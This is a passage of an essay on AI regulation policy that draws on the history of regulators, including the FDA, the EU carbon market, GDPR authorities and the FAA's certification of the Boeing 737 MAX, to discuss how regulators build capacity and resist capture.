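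The evidence is suggestive at best. Many of these reforms came in the 1990s, when inflation was falling in much of the world, so it's hard to isolate each law's effect. The evidence for the seesaw, in which reforms lead governments to spend more, is thinner than the evidence on inflation, and spending might rise after a reform for unrelated reasons.

The US Clean Water Act did the most good in the more corrupt states, which looks inconsistent with these results. But those states had federal enforcement, which probably puts them in the middle of the global range of state capacity.

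If a government makes its AI regulator independent, ministers can't ask the regulator to go easy on a favoured developer, but they can still give that company subsidies, public contracts or cheap land for data centres. Subsidies don't make an unsafe model safer, but they leave the regulator able to block it, so the rule might survive.

### Who builds the state in the meantime

The fiercest debate about the order of reforms has been over democracy. Some political scientists advise putting off elections until a country has a working state and the rule of law. In a 2007 reply, *How Democracies Emerge*, Thomas Carothers of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this advice a fallacy.

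Carothers's main objection is that the plan depends on the autocrats who govern during the delay, and they seldom want independent courts or a civil service they can't control. Most of them couldn't build these things even if they wanted to, and outsiders such as the United States have little influence over whether they do. The delay can therefore go on indefinitely. Carothers prefers gradualism, which means introducing the main elements of political competition step by step, beginning now.

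Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder, whose book *Electing to Fight* made the case for sequencing, replied in *Exchange* (2007). They argue that countries starting to move from dictatorship towards elections are especially prone to civil and international war, while countries that already have a functioning bureaucracy and the beginnings of a legal system have often become democratic peacefully. They conclude that outsiders should encourage institutions before mass elections whenever possible.

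By writing "whenever possible", Mansfield and Snyder concede part of Carothers's point, since it often won't be possible. They disagree with him largely over whether it is worse to hold elections too soon and start a war, as they fear, or never to hold them and let a dictatorship last, as he fears.

*State-building prior to democratisation does not enhance economic development*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, reports a later test using the histories of more than 180 countries. It found little evidence that building the state before democratising leads to faster growth, and the order in which countries built their institutions didn't seem to matter much. This weakens one argument for the state-first view, but Mansfield and Snyder were mainly worried about war, not growth.

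Carothers's objection applies to waiting to regulate AI and, to some extent, to preparing first. A government that postpones rules until its regulator is ready also decides how much money the regulator gets, and may have promised voters that AI will make them rich. Companies that benefit from the delay can lobby to prolong it. The objection applies less to preparing first if the law fixes a budget and a date for the rules to take effect, though legislators can move dates, as the EU did with the AI Act.

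Like the advice on freeing banks, Mansfield and Snyder's advice is to hold back the dangerous activity while institutions catch up, which makes it harder to use as an argument for delaying AI rules.

### Weak institutions and markets in China

*How China Escaped the Poverty Trap* (Ang 2016) starts from a circular problem. Rich countries have professional bureaucracies, courts and secure property rights. These seem necessary for growth, but countries seem to need wealth to afford them. Yuen Yuen Ang, a political scientist, argues that China escaped this problem because its markets and government changed each other in three steps. Officials first used weak institutions to build markets. The markets then created the demand and the money for stronger institutions, and those institutions preserved the markets.

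In what Ang calls "directed improvisation", the central government set broad goals and local officials worked out how to reach them. In the early years, some local governments had officials from almost every department recruiting investors through their personal contacts. This went against textbook public administration, but it suited poor towns with few professionals and many connections. Richer towns later moved to specialised agencies. According to LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2017), the institutions that achieve take-off differ from those that preserve markets later.

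Ang's account contradicts the idea that a government must have strong institutions before it starts. But Ang doesn't think that improvement is automatic, and the account is mostly about officials trying to attract business. Those officials wanted the same thing as investors, whereas a regulator has to stop companies from doing something profitable. Local officials in China who were good at attracting business were also under-reporting air pollution.

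Andrews and colleagues' scores don't fit Ang's account well either, since they show China's state capability slipping slightly between 1996 and 2012, during some of its fastest growth. Perhaps the scores are too crude to capture the changes Ang describes, or growth increased the demands on the state faster than its capability improved. Andrews and colleagues favour the second explanation, and note that many observers think growth has put pressure on governments in both India and China.

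### Small attempts at a local problem

Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews recommend in *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)* (2012) that governments start immediately on something small rather than wait. Officials begin with a problem that people in the country agree exists, instead of a solution that worked abroad. Their superiors let them try things that may not work. They try something, quickly check whether it helped, and try again with changes. They also involve many people, so that the reform doesn't depend on one enthusiastic minister.

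A donor can support this by paying for results. Under "cash on delivery" aid, which Pritchett and colleagues discuss favourably, the donor and the government agree on a target, the government chooses how to pursue it, and the donor pays once a third party has verified the progress. The government therefore earns nothing for merely copying a foreign agency's organisation chart.

For an AI regulator, this might mean starting with a problem that officials already receive complaints about, such as fraud using cloned voices. The regulator could require companies to report cases, check within a few months whether the reports are useful, and change the form or the deadline. This is a cautious version of regulating now, because companies would have a binding duty from the start.

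The method's limits matter more for frontier AI than for schools or customs. It needs failures that are small and quick to notice, and rare catastrophes are neither. It also relies on problems that local people already recognise, while some of the risks that worry AI researchers haven't yet harmed anyone. A regulator could use the method to improve its incident reports, but it couldn't use trial and error to find out whether a new model would help somebody build a biological weapon.

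## How running a regulatory programme can build technical capacity

Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews's advice to start small assumes that officials get better with practice, as does the strategy of regulating now. Supporters of that strategy often go further and argue that regulators acquire data, skilled staff and money mainly because they have rules to enforce. This argument combines four mechanisms, any of which can work while the others fail.

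### Four ways a programme can add capacity

A duty to report can give a government data on a whole industry that it couldn't otherwise get, including data from firms that would never have volunteered any. The reports need a common format, and somebody has to check some of them. In Surat, for example, data from emissions monitors showed that the first pollution cap was far too high.

Voluntary reporting works much less well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began a pilot study of bad reactions to medicines in 1955, after doctors linked an antibiotic, chloramphenicol, to fatal blood disorders. Hospitals and pharmacists could choose whether to report, and the FDA's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research* says reports were normally scarce. By 1963, almost 200 of the country's several thousand hospitals were taking part. Compulsory reports can be useless too,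 if firms falsify them, as Gujarat's factories did, or if nobody has time to read them.

Casework trains staff. Someone who has judged fifty applications has seen mistakes and tricks that no manual lists. To build skill this way, a regulator needs a steady supply of cases, staff who stay long enough to learn from them, and a way of finding out whether its decisions were right. The feedback is usually lopsided. A drug regulator learns that it approved a dangerous drug when patients fall ill, but it doesn't find out that it rejected a good one, because nobody takes it. Casework may therefore teach officials caution more reliably than accuracy.

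Frontier AI offers fewer cases to learn from than medicine does. AI safety institutes mostly test models without the power to block them, which gives them some practice but no experience of making decisions and dealing with the consequences.

A legal mandate can also bring in money, from the legislature or from fees. Officials who can't finish a task the law requires have a good argument for a bigger budget. But legislators can take credit for a law without funding it. In 1938 Congress required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. Seventeen years later, a committee of industry leaders and consumers recommended at least tripling the agency's staff and increasing its budget as much as fourfold.

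Finally, firms, auditors and the public adapt to a regulator in ways that help it survive. Companies hire compliance staff, laboratories learn to run the required tests, and customers come to expect certification labels. Marc Law's *How do Regulators Regulate?* (2006) studies how the FDA enforced food and drug law from 1907 to 1938. The agency had little power to deter offenders, and Law argues that it could enforce the rules effectively only where it could offer something to firms that complied, such as certifying their quality or helping them improve their products. In a separate history, Law gives the example of shrimp packers on the Gulf coast, whose packages from 1934 carried the label "Production supervised by the U.S. Food and Drug Administration".

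The makers of patent medicines, whose sales depended on false claims, had no use for this sort of help, and they escaped effective federal control until 1938. An AI developer might similarly welcome a government test that reassures its business customers but fight one that could delay a release. Firms that value a regulator's approval also have a reason to influence the regulator, so this mechanism can make it both more secure and less independent.

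### Why governments invest, and why some never start

In Besley and Persson's model, governments build capacity when they expect to use it. For the capacity to tax, the value of an extra unit to the group in power is

*v* = *qE* + (1 − *q*)(*s* − *w*)*b*

*q* is the chance that the country will need public goods so badly that even selfish rulers will pay for them, and *E* is the value of a unit of public money in that case. The other terms cover the case in which rulers take money from one group and give it to their own. *s* is the ruling group's chance of staying in power, *w* is its share of the country's productive wealth, and *b* is how strongly rulers favour their own side.

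Let *s* = 0.3, *w* = 0.5 and *b* = 1. If *q* is 0, *v* is −0.2, and the government won't invest, because it would be building a tax system for its rivals to use against it. If *q* is 0.2 and *E* is 2, *v* is 0.24 and investment is worthwhile. A shared need can therefore give even an insecure government a reason to build institutions that will outlast it.

Governments invest in state capacity when they expect to need public money in the future, but Besley and Persson find that an urgent need now reduces investment, because money spent on building capacity isn't available for the emergency. A disaster can still lead to a stronger regulator if it convinces politicians that there will be more disasters.

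Applied to regulation, the model implies that a binding rule encourages investment in capacity because it makes future use of the regulator more likely, provided the government expects somebody to enforce the rule. A firm date for a future rule might encourage investment just as much, which is a reason to prepare before the rule takes effect rather than wait.

John Huber and Nolan McCarty, two political scientists, give a more pessimistic account in *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*. In their model, officials often miss the outcome they aim for. If an official aims at *a*, the result can land anywhere within Ω of it, so a larger Ω means a less capable bureaucracy. These errors lower everyone's utility by Ω²/6 on average, because utility falls with the square of the distance between the outcome and what a person wants.

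Incapacity has a less obvious cost too. An official who ignores a law risks a penalty, but one who tries to obey may miss the target and get the same penalty. If errors are large, trying harder makes little difference. As long as penalties are modest, a law can move an official's aim away from the official's own preference by at most

π / (θΩ)

where π is the penalty times the chance of being caught, and θ is twice the chance that the official's action stands without a court or the president overriding it.

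Suppose the legislature wants an outcome of 0, the official wants 1, and the current outcome is 1. Let π and θ both be 1, and let any correction move the outcome to 0. The legislature's loss is 1 if it does nothing. The table shows its loss if it passes a law.

| Size of errors, Ω | Closest the official will aim to 0 | Average cost with a law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
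| 4 | 0.75 | 1.61 |

With errors (Ω) of 4, the legislature is better off without the law and has little reason to improve the bureaucracy. A reform that cut Ω to 3.5 would reduce the legislature's loss from passing the law to 1.28, which is still worse than doing nothing, so it would gain nothing by paying for the reform. Only a reform that cut errors by about a quarter would make the law worth passing. Huber and McCarty's *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004) concludes that politicians in countries with weak bureaucracies are trapped, with little incentive to reform either the bureaucracy or other institutions, such as courts, on which policy depends.

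Officials in this model, as in Besley and Persson's, can't learn on the job. But if a few years of enforcing the law brought Ω down from 4 to 2, the legislature in the example would lose 0.61 a year at first and gain 0.54 a year afterwards. That could easily be worthwhile over a decade, but perhaps not to a politician who faces an election in two years. Legislators therefore often need outside pressure, such as a scandal, a disaster or an international obligation.

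### The FDA before and after its laws

The FDA grew by regulating, but it had some expertise before it had any rules. Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the US Department of Agriculture, had been studying food adulteration since 1883. In 1902 he received $5,000 to test preservatives on human volunteers, whom newspapers made famous as the "poison squad". The department founded its Drug Laboratory the same year, with a staff of one.

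When Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act in 1906, it gave enforcement to Wiley's Bureau of Chemistry. The FDA's *Harvey Washington Wiley* attributes this choice to the bureau's scientific qualifications. Between 1906 and 1912, the bureau's staff grew from 110 to 146 and its annual funding from $155,000 to $963,780. Enforcing the act also took the bureau's chemists out of the laboratory and into food and drug plants.

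The law enlarged the bureau, but the bureau also helped produce the law, since Wiley had campaigned for it for years. Coppin and High, in a critical history, argue that Wiley was secretly allied with companies that stood to benefit, and that he wanted the law partly to build up the bureau. Even if they are too harsh, the bureau was already capable and seeking more work before the law passed. Law and Libecap, however, find in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* that the groups behind the Act could not shape the agency that enforced it, and so didn't benefit as they had expected.

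For the next three decades, the agency often knew about dangers it had no power to stop. In 1934 it investigated diet products containing dinitrophenol, which speeds up the metabolism and caused many deaths and injuries. Because the law didn't require drugs to be safe, the agency could only post warnings. Besley and Persson find that a government's legal capacity and its capacity to tax are each worth more when it has the other. The FDA's expertise in chemistry and its legal powers seem to complement each other in the same way.

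The agency had lobbied for a stronger law since the early 1930s, but the patent medicine industry had blocked it. In 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, dissolved in a chemical relative of antifreeze. The company hadn't tested it for safety, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit safety tests before selling a new drug. According to Law, no earlier bill had proposed this requirement.

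More than 1,200 applications arrived in the first year, and reviewing them became most of the Drug Division's work. The law required companies to run tests they could previously skip, which gave the agency's doctors new data and cases to judge.

This mattered when the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to let the application take effect because the safety data were inadequate, despite pressure from the company. By late 1961 it was clear that the drug caused severe birth defects, and thousands of babies in Europe were affected. Kelsey could keep refusing because the 1938 law put the burden of proof on the company. But the law barely covered drugs given to patients as part of testing, and Merrell had already distributed more than two million tablets in the United States for that purpose.

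Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA more control over clinical trials. The agency reorganised its new-drug division into five branches and put Kelsey in charge of the one that checked proposed trials.

### Borrowing experts to review old drugs

The 1962 law also required the FDA to find out whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 worked. It lacked the staff and range of specialists for this, so in 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences to do the first assessment. The National Academies' *The Drug Efficacy Study* (2013) reports that 180 specialists in thirty panels evaluated each claim separately, using evidence from the manufacturers, the FDA's files, the medical literature and further requests to the companies. *Cardiovascular Drugs*, an editorial on the study, reports that two panels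 handled about 300 heart and circulation products.

The panels took three years to consider more than 16,000 therapeutic claims. The FDA then took far longer to turn their opinions into legal decisions. It had taken final action on 90% of the products by September 1981. By 1984 it had classified 2,225 of 3,443 products as effective and 1,051 as not effective, with 167 still pending.

Some cases lasted much longer. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision from April 2022 in a proceeding that dates from 1975, and a few others remain open. Manufacturers can usually keep selling a drug until its case ends, so they benefit from delay. The agency could recruit outside doctors to judge the evidence, but it had to carry out the legal process itself. An AI regulator might likewise find it easy to recruit academics to evaluate a model but much harder to get the model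 withdrawn.

The FDA did learn from the review. It developed a shorter application for drugs whose effectiveness it had already established, and Congress built on that idea in 1984 when it made generic drugs easier to approve. In 1972 the FDA began a similar review of medicines sold without a prescription. There were hundreds of thousands of these products, so it assembled panels to assess about 1,000 active ingredients instead of judging each product.

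Some of the agency's growth might have happened without regulation, because the US government as a whole expanded enormously between 1906 and 1962 and the country was rich enough to pay for it. But the safety data almost certainly wouldn't have appeared without the 1938 law, since companies such as the maker of Elixir Sulfanilamide had been selling untested drugs. The effect on budgets is less clear, because the agency was still badly short of staff in 1955. Each new law also built on skills the agency had acquired under the previous one, and a government starting from nothing would not have those skills.

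### Paying for reviewers with industry fees

By the 1980s the FDA took 24 to 36 months on average to approve a drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let it charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The number of staff reviewing new drugs rose from 1,277 in 1992 to 2,503 in 2004, according to the FDA's white paper *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, and the average approval time fell to about 14 months by the late 1990s. *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, also credits the fees with speeding up approvals by paying for more reviewers.

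Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) tested this using 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff, and the amount of funding appeared to matter much more than whether it came from fees or taxes. This is good evidence that staff were the bottleneck, but the estimate can't hold for large changes. At that rate, the 1,226 reviewers added by 2004 would have shortened reviews by about 40 months, which is longer than reviews originally took. There must have been diminishing returns, and staffing may also have risen at the same time as other improvements.

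The fees also didn't make the whole agency bigger, at least at first. HealthDay's *FDA Approving, Recalling Drugs at a Faster Pace* reports auditors' figures showing that drug review gained about 1,000 posts between 1993 and 2001 while the rest of the agency lost about 1,000. Over the same period, the share of the review budget that came from fees rose from 7% to 51%. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration* also records a decline in research funding between 1980 and 2007. Fees pay for the quick answers that companies want, so a regulator that relies on them may become excellent at reviewing applications while it loses the staff who inspect factories or study new hazards.

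Faster drug review may have reduced safety, although the evidence is weak. BioCentury's *GAO reports on PDUFA* (2002) describes a dispute over whether the FDA had to withdraw more drugs after the fees began. The GAO said that the percentage of recently approved drugs withdrawn for safety reasons had risen, though the size of the rise depended on the years chosen. The FDA replied that the rise appeared only in one four-year period and there were too few withdrawals to draw conclusions.

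Trained staff are also expensive to keep. The auditors found that biologists, medical officers and other drug review staff left at higher rates than their counterparts in other federal agencies, and FDA officials partly blamed better pay in the private sector. An AI regulator would probably find it even harder to keep its engineers.

The agency as a whole did eventually grow, from 9,039 staff in the 2007 financial year to 19,116 in the 2024 budget, according to AgencyIQ. That expansion came a century after the 1906 Act, so it is little evidence of what an agency can achieve in its first few years.

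### Europe's trial carbon market

The European Union's carbon market built one kind of capacity much faster. It began in January 2005 with a three-year trial phase that covered power stations and factories responsible for nearly half of the EU's carbon dioxide emissions. Each operator had to hand over one permit for every tonne it emitted and have an independent verifier check its annual emissions figures.

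National governments decided how many permits to issue without knowing how much each plant emitted. They relied heavily on figures and forecasts from the companies, which wanted as many free permits as possible. In the spring of 2006, the first verified data showed that plants had emitted around 4% less than their permits allowed in 2005. The price of a permit fell from about €30 to less than half that within weeks. By the end of 2007 it was close to zero, because operators couldn't carry permits from the trial phase over into the next one.

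The trial was disappointing as a way of cutting emissions, but it gave the European Commission verified figures for more than 10,000 sites. The Commission used them to reject many governments' proposals for 2008 to 2012, and brought the overall cap for those years to about 6.5% below 2005 emissions. The regulator in Surat corrected its cap in the same way, though it took a few months and the EU took three years.

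The Commission had the figures but lacked the authority to cut countries' permits based on them. Poland and Estonia challenged its cuts, and in 2009 an EU court ruled that it had exceeded its powers. From 2013 a single cap for the whole EU replaced the national plans. The data didn't prevent surprises either. The recession that began in 2008 cut emissions and again left a large surplus of permits. Criminals also used permit trading to steal billions of euros in value added tax, a fraud that few environment ministries were equipped to notice.

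The case for causation is fairly strong here. EU countries already had environmental inspectors and national estimates based on fuel use, but most had no verified figures for individual plants, and no obvious reason to collect them until permits had a price. The market also covered the eight formerly communist countries that had joined the EU the year before. Poland's results arrived late because its permit registry wasn't working in time, and results were also late from Cyprus, Malta and Luxembourg, one of the richest countries in the world. But the new members had spent years rebuilding their administrations to qualify, so they weren't typical of poorer countries.

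The EU may not have needed a carbon market to get emissions data. In 2009, the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered large emitters to report their greenhouse gas emissions but did not cap them. This produced plant-level data without a price crash. The approach closely resembles the strategy in *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance. It argues that governments should spend heavily on recruiting experts and setting up secure testing and information-sharing before they impose restrictive rules, because these take years.

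A disclosure duty can therefore provide the data without the restriction, but companies and regulators may take less care over its accuracy. A company that pays for every tonne will argue about its figures, which gives the regulator a reason to check them. In Surat, plants that had monitors but were not in the market left larger gaps in their data. Reporting alone also gives officials no practice in setting a limit and correcting it when it turns out to be wrong.

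### Bigger data protection authorities, slow cases

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. It also requires governments to give their data protection authorities enough staff and money. By the European Commission's count, the authorities' combined staff grew by 42% and their combined budgets by 49% between 2016 and 2019.

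Ireland's authority matters most because many of the largest American technology companies have their European headquarters there, and under the regulation the authority where a company has its European headquarters usually leads investigations into it. The Irish authority's budget rose from under €2 million in 2014 to nearly €12 million in 2018. Much of that increase came before the regulation applied, while Ireland was preparing for it. This fits the idea that governments invest in capacity they expect to need, though a row over Facebook's transfers of European data to the United States had also embarrassed the authority into asking for more money.

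On the day the GDPR took effect, the campaign group noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to consent to the use of their data. The Irish authority announced fines totalling €390 million in January 2023, more than four and a half years later. France's authority, founded in 1978, received complaints about Google the same week as noyb's complaint and fined it €50 million within eight months. It could act alone because Google's Irish office didn't make the relevant decisions at the time.

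The French authority's forty years of practice can't explain the whole difference. The Irish cases had to go through a procedure that let other countries' authorities object, and they did. Those authorities also disagreed with the Irish one about the law, and they overruled it in the Facebook and Instagram case. More staff can't fix a slow procedure, and in 2025 the EU adopted another regulation that sets deadlines for cross-border investigations.

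Ireland's first fine against a big technology company under the regulation was €450,000, imposed on Twitter in December 2020 for failing to report a data breach within 72 hours and to document it properly. The case took almost two years even though the violation was simple, but it fits the evidence from pollution control that new regulators do best with duties that are easy to check.

The data protection law probably caused the authorities to grow, since the law required it and so many grew at once. The authorities already existed, because a 1995 directive had required EU countries to have them, and some countries had them long before that. The law's effect shows that a legal mandate can quickly add staff to an existing agency, and that the agency may need several more years to achieve much with them.

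### The programmes that left no history

All of these examples come from rich or fairly rich places. The FDA could consult 180 medical specialists because American universities and hospitals employed them, and Europe's carbon market could require verified figures because engineering and accounting firms could verify them. A country without such experts would get less out of the same law.

Successful regulators also leave more evidence. They publish annual reports, collect data that economists analyse, and employ historians to write about their founders. An agency that never hired anyone leaves only a statute and perhaps a newspaper story. We know about the failures of Russia's anti-monopoly commission and India's river plan because researchers happened to study them. Among all the regulators that governments have set up in the past century, the share that learned by doing is probably much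 lower than these cases suggest.

Part of this bias follows from Huber and McCarty's trap. Where the bureaucracy is weak, politicians have little reason to pass a demanding law, so the governments that pass one tend to be those that already expect to be able to enforce it. Some of the later growth in capacity therefore comes from the strength they started with. The best test would assign the same duties at random to capable and weak agencies, but nobody has done that for a whole regulatory programme.

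## How regulators keep or lose their independence

A regulator that learns by doing learns mostly from the firms it regulates. It reads their data, talks to their engineers and hires people they have trained, because few others understand the industry. This builds the regulator's technical capacity, but it also gives the firms ways to influence the regulator, which can reduce its independence.

### What counts as capture

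The economist George Stigler set out the best-known theory of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A government can help an industry, for example by keeping out new competitors or fixing prices, and the industry can give politicians votes and money in return. Firms organise to get this help because each stands to gain a lot, while most customers don't organise against it because each loses only a little. Stigler concluded that industries usually acquire regulation, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which hadn't let anyone start a new major US airline since its creation in 1938.

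In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, firms pay to escape rules, but in Stigler's theory they also pay to get them. An AI developer might welcome an expensive licence for training large models if smaller rivals couldn't afford one. But Stigler's theory has trouble explaining some later events, such as Congress's decision in 1978 to start removing the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over fares and routes, despite objections from most of the big airlines.

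A rule that suits an industry can also suit everyone else, so Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition of capture requires intent and action by the industry. To meet it, a critic has to give a defensible account of what the public interest required and show that the industry did enough to have plausibly caused policy to shift away from it. Most accusations of capture include little evidence of the industry's role in that shift.

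Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence makes regulation less useful but still worth having. Only strong capture is a reason to withhold a rule.

### How firms gain influence

A regulator that can't test a product has to rely on the maker's account of it. Companies can also submit so much technical material that nobody else can keep up, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture". *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments sent to US agencies about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and legal sources. Companies don't seem to be overwhelming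 agencies with studies through public comments. But citation counts don't measure influence, and public comments exclude private meetings and unpublished test results.

Comments are also only one form of lobbying. Tran and colleagues cite research finding that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. The study's explanation is that agencies acknowledge comments to protect themselves in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

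Hiring can also compromise regulators' independence, because they need people who have worked in the industry and their staff may want better-paid jobs there later. An official hoping for such a job could go easy on a future employer, or could enforce the rules aggressively to advertise an expertise that companies will pay for. Studies have found evidence of both. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that the extra patents were of lower quality. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers who left the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, for law firms that defend its targets. On average these lawyers had been tougher enforcers, though those based in Washington showed signs of leniency.

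Industry funding most threatens a regulator's independence when firms can switch to another regulator. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings institutions it oversaw, and the largest, Washington Mutual, supplied 12% to 15% of its revenue. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the office from another federal supervisor. Washington Mutual collapsed the following year, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the office. Drug companies can't choose an alternative to the FDA, so user fees carry less of this risk there, though they favour the quick reviews that companies want.

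Politicians control a regulator's budget, senior appointments and legal powers. If they use this control on an industry's behalf, that may be capture. If they instead press for lenient enforcement because voters want cheap fuel, that isn't capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, but the regulator is no more independent than a captured one.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX case combines most of these routes. Two of the airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. New flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, contributed to both crashes.

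The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of every US-made airliner. The law lets it delegate much of the checking to qualified outsiders, and aviation authorities elsewhere also delegate. For decades the FAA appointed individuals, including manufacturers' employees, who dealt with its engineers directly. In 2005 it created a programme that let large manufacturers appoint and manage these people themselves. About 1,500 Boeing employees came to act as the FAA's "authorized representatives" while Boeing paid and supervised them.

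The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA had meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep its own engineers for anything new. MCAS was new, but the agency, after first keeping responsibility for the MCAS safety documents, delegated that to Boeing too.

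A lack of staff encouraged this. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The new programme also put Boeing managers between the representatives and the FAA's experts, partly so that the experts would have fewer questions to answer. This saved time, but it deprived the FAA of information and of practice, which Boeing's staff gained instead. An international review concluded that the office's engineers may have been too little involved to judge whether the aircraft complied.

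Investigators found that Boeing's representatives had kept important facts from the FAA, in several cases because no rule required them to disclose those facts. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Several representatives knew this and didn't tell the FAA. When Boeing redesigned MCAS in 2016 to give it more control over the aircraft, some FAA test pilots knew, but the FAA group responsible for pilot training didn't. That group let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

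In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who replied perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. The FAA's senior managers also sided with Boeing against their own specialists, for example over protecting the 787 from lightning. Penalties did little to counter the pressure. In 2015 Boeing settled 13 enforcement cases for $12 million, with another $24 million due if it broke the agreement. Its gross profit was more than $80 billion over the period when most of the violations occurred.

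The House committee's staff called this regulatory capture. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process didn't ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent. The strongest evidence of capture is therefore in how the process developed. The FAA decided to expand delegation after recommendations from a 2012 committee co-chaired by an FAA manager, Ali Bahrami, and a Boeing employee. Bahrami left for an aerospace trade association in 2013 and returned in 2017 as the FAA's head of aviation safety.

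Congress also pushed for delegation. A 2018 law directed the FAA to make full use of its powers to delegate (Elias 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). The president signed it about three weeks before the first crash. Boeing had a motive and some influence, but delegation also suited an understaffed agency and a Congress that wanted faster approvals. The case probably meets Carpenter and Moss's test in part, but it is hard to say how much of the change the industry caused.

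In December 2020 Congress repealed those 2018 provisions and tightened the system. The Office of Senator Cantwell's *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability* sets out the main changes:

- The FAA approves and removes manufacturers' representatives, and assigns its own advisers to stay in contact with them.
- Company managers who harass or threaten a representative face fines.
- The FAA can't delegate work on safety-critical features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.
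- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, with a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to do so.
- FAA staff can no longer earn bonuses for meeting manufacturers' schedules.
- The law authorises $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep technical staff, though Congress still had to vote the money.

In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. A month later, an expert group created by the 2020 law reported that Boeing managers could still retaliate against representatives through decisions on pay and furloughs.

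After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final certificate for each new MAX. The FAA (2026) reports that it and Boeing began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks in September 2025, and that inspectors found comparable quality in both sets of weeks. In July 2026 the FAA returned the whole task to Boeing. Comparing a delegate's work with the regulator's own is a sensible way to decide how far to trust the delegate. But this comparison covered the quality of finished aircraft, whereas the MCAS failure was in judging a new design.

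### The offshore drilling regulator

The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States, had conflicting duties. It inspected rigs for safety, but also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected billions of dollars a year in royalties. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill.

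The Minerals Management Service had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. The presidential commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon spill found that the agency lacked the resources, training and petroleum engineering experience to ensure safe drilling. Its rules did not require the pressure test whose results the crew misread before the blowout.

The agency also struggled to stay independent. One inspector examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job there. The agency spent years trying to require safety management plans while the industry resisted, and in 2003 the White House opposed the agency's attempt to collect better data on warning signs.

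The political scientist Christopher Carrigan argues in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book that this wasn't really capture, because the agency's emphasis on production and revenue largely reflected what elected politicians wanted. He seems at least partly right, which suggests that protecting the agency only from the industry would not have been enough. After the spill, the government split leasing, safety and revenue collection among separate bodies. This gave the safety inspectors a clearer job, but they still needed more staff and training.

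### Companies and AI rules

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how industry influences US policy on general-purpose AI. The experts mainly feared that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and the management of information in 9.

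These figures show what experts worry about, not how often companies succeed, and they wouldn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of evidence. But they point to forms of influence that a study of public comments would miss. If a company persuades officials that only distant risks matter, or only present ones, it may never need to oppose a particular clause. Influence over academics is especially troublesome for a regulator that plans to borrow outside experts.

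Companies can also play countries off against each other. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) analyses this problem. In the model, as described in ProMarket, a government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies choose whether to comply or evade. The government can then step up enforcement or tolerate the evasion, and companies can leave the market. Governments also compete for AI investment, so a company can use one government's more generous terms to put pressure on another.

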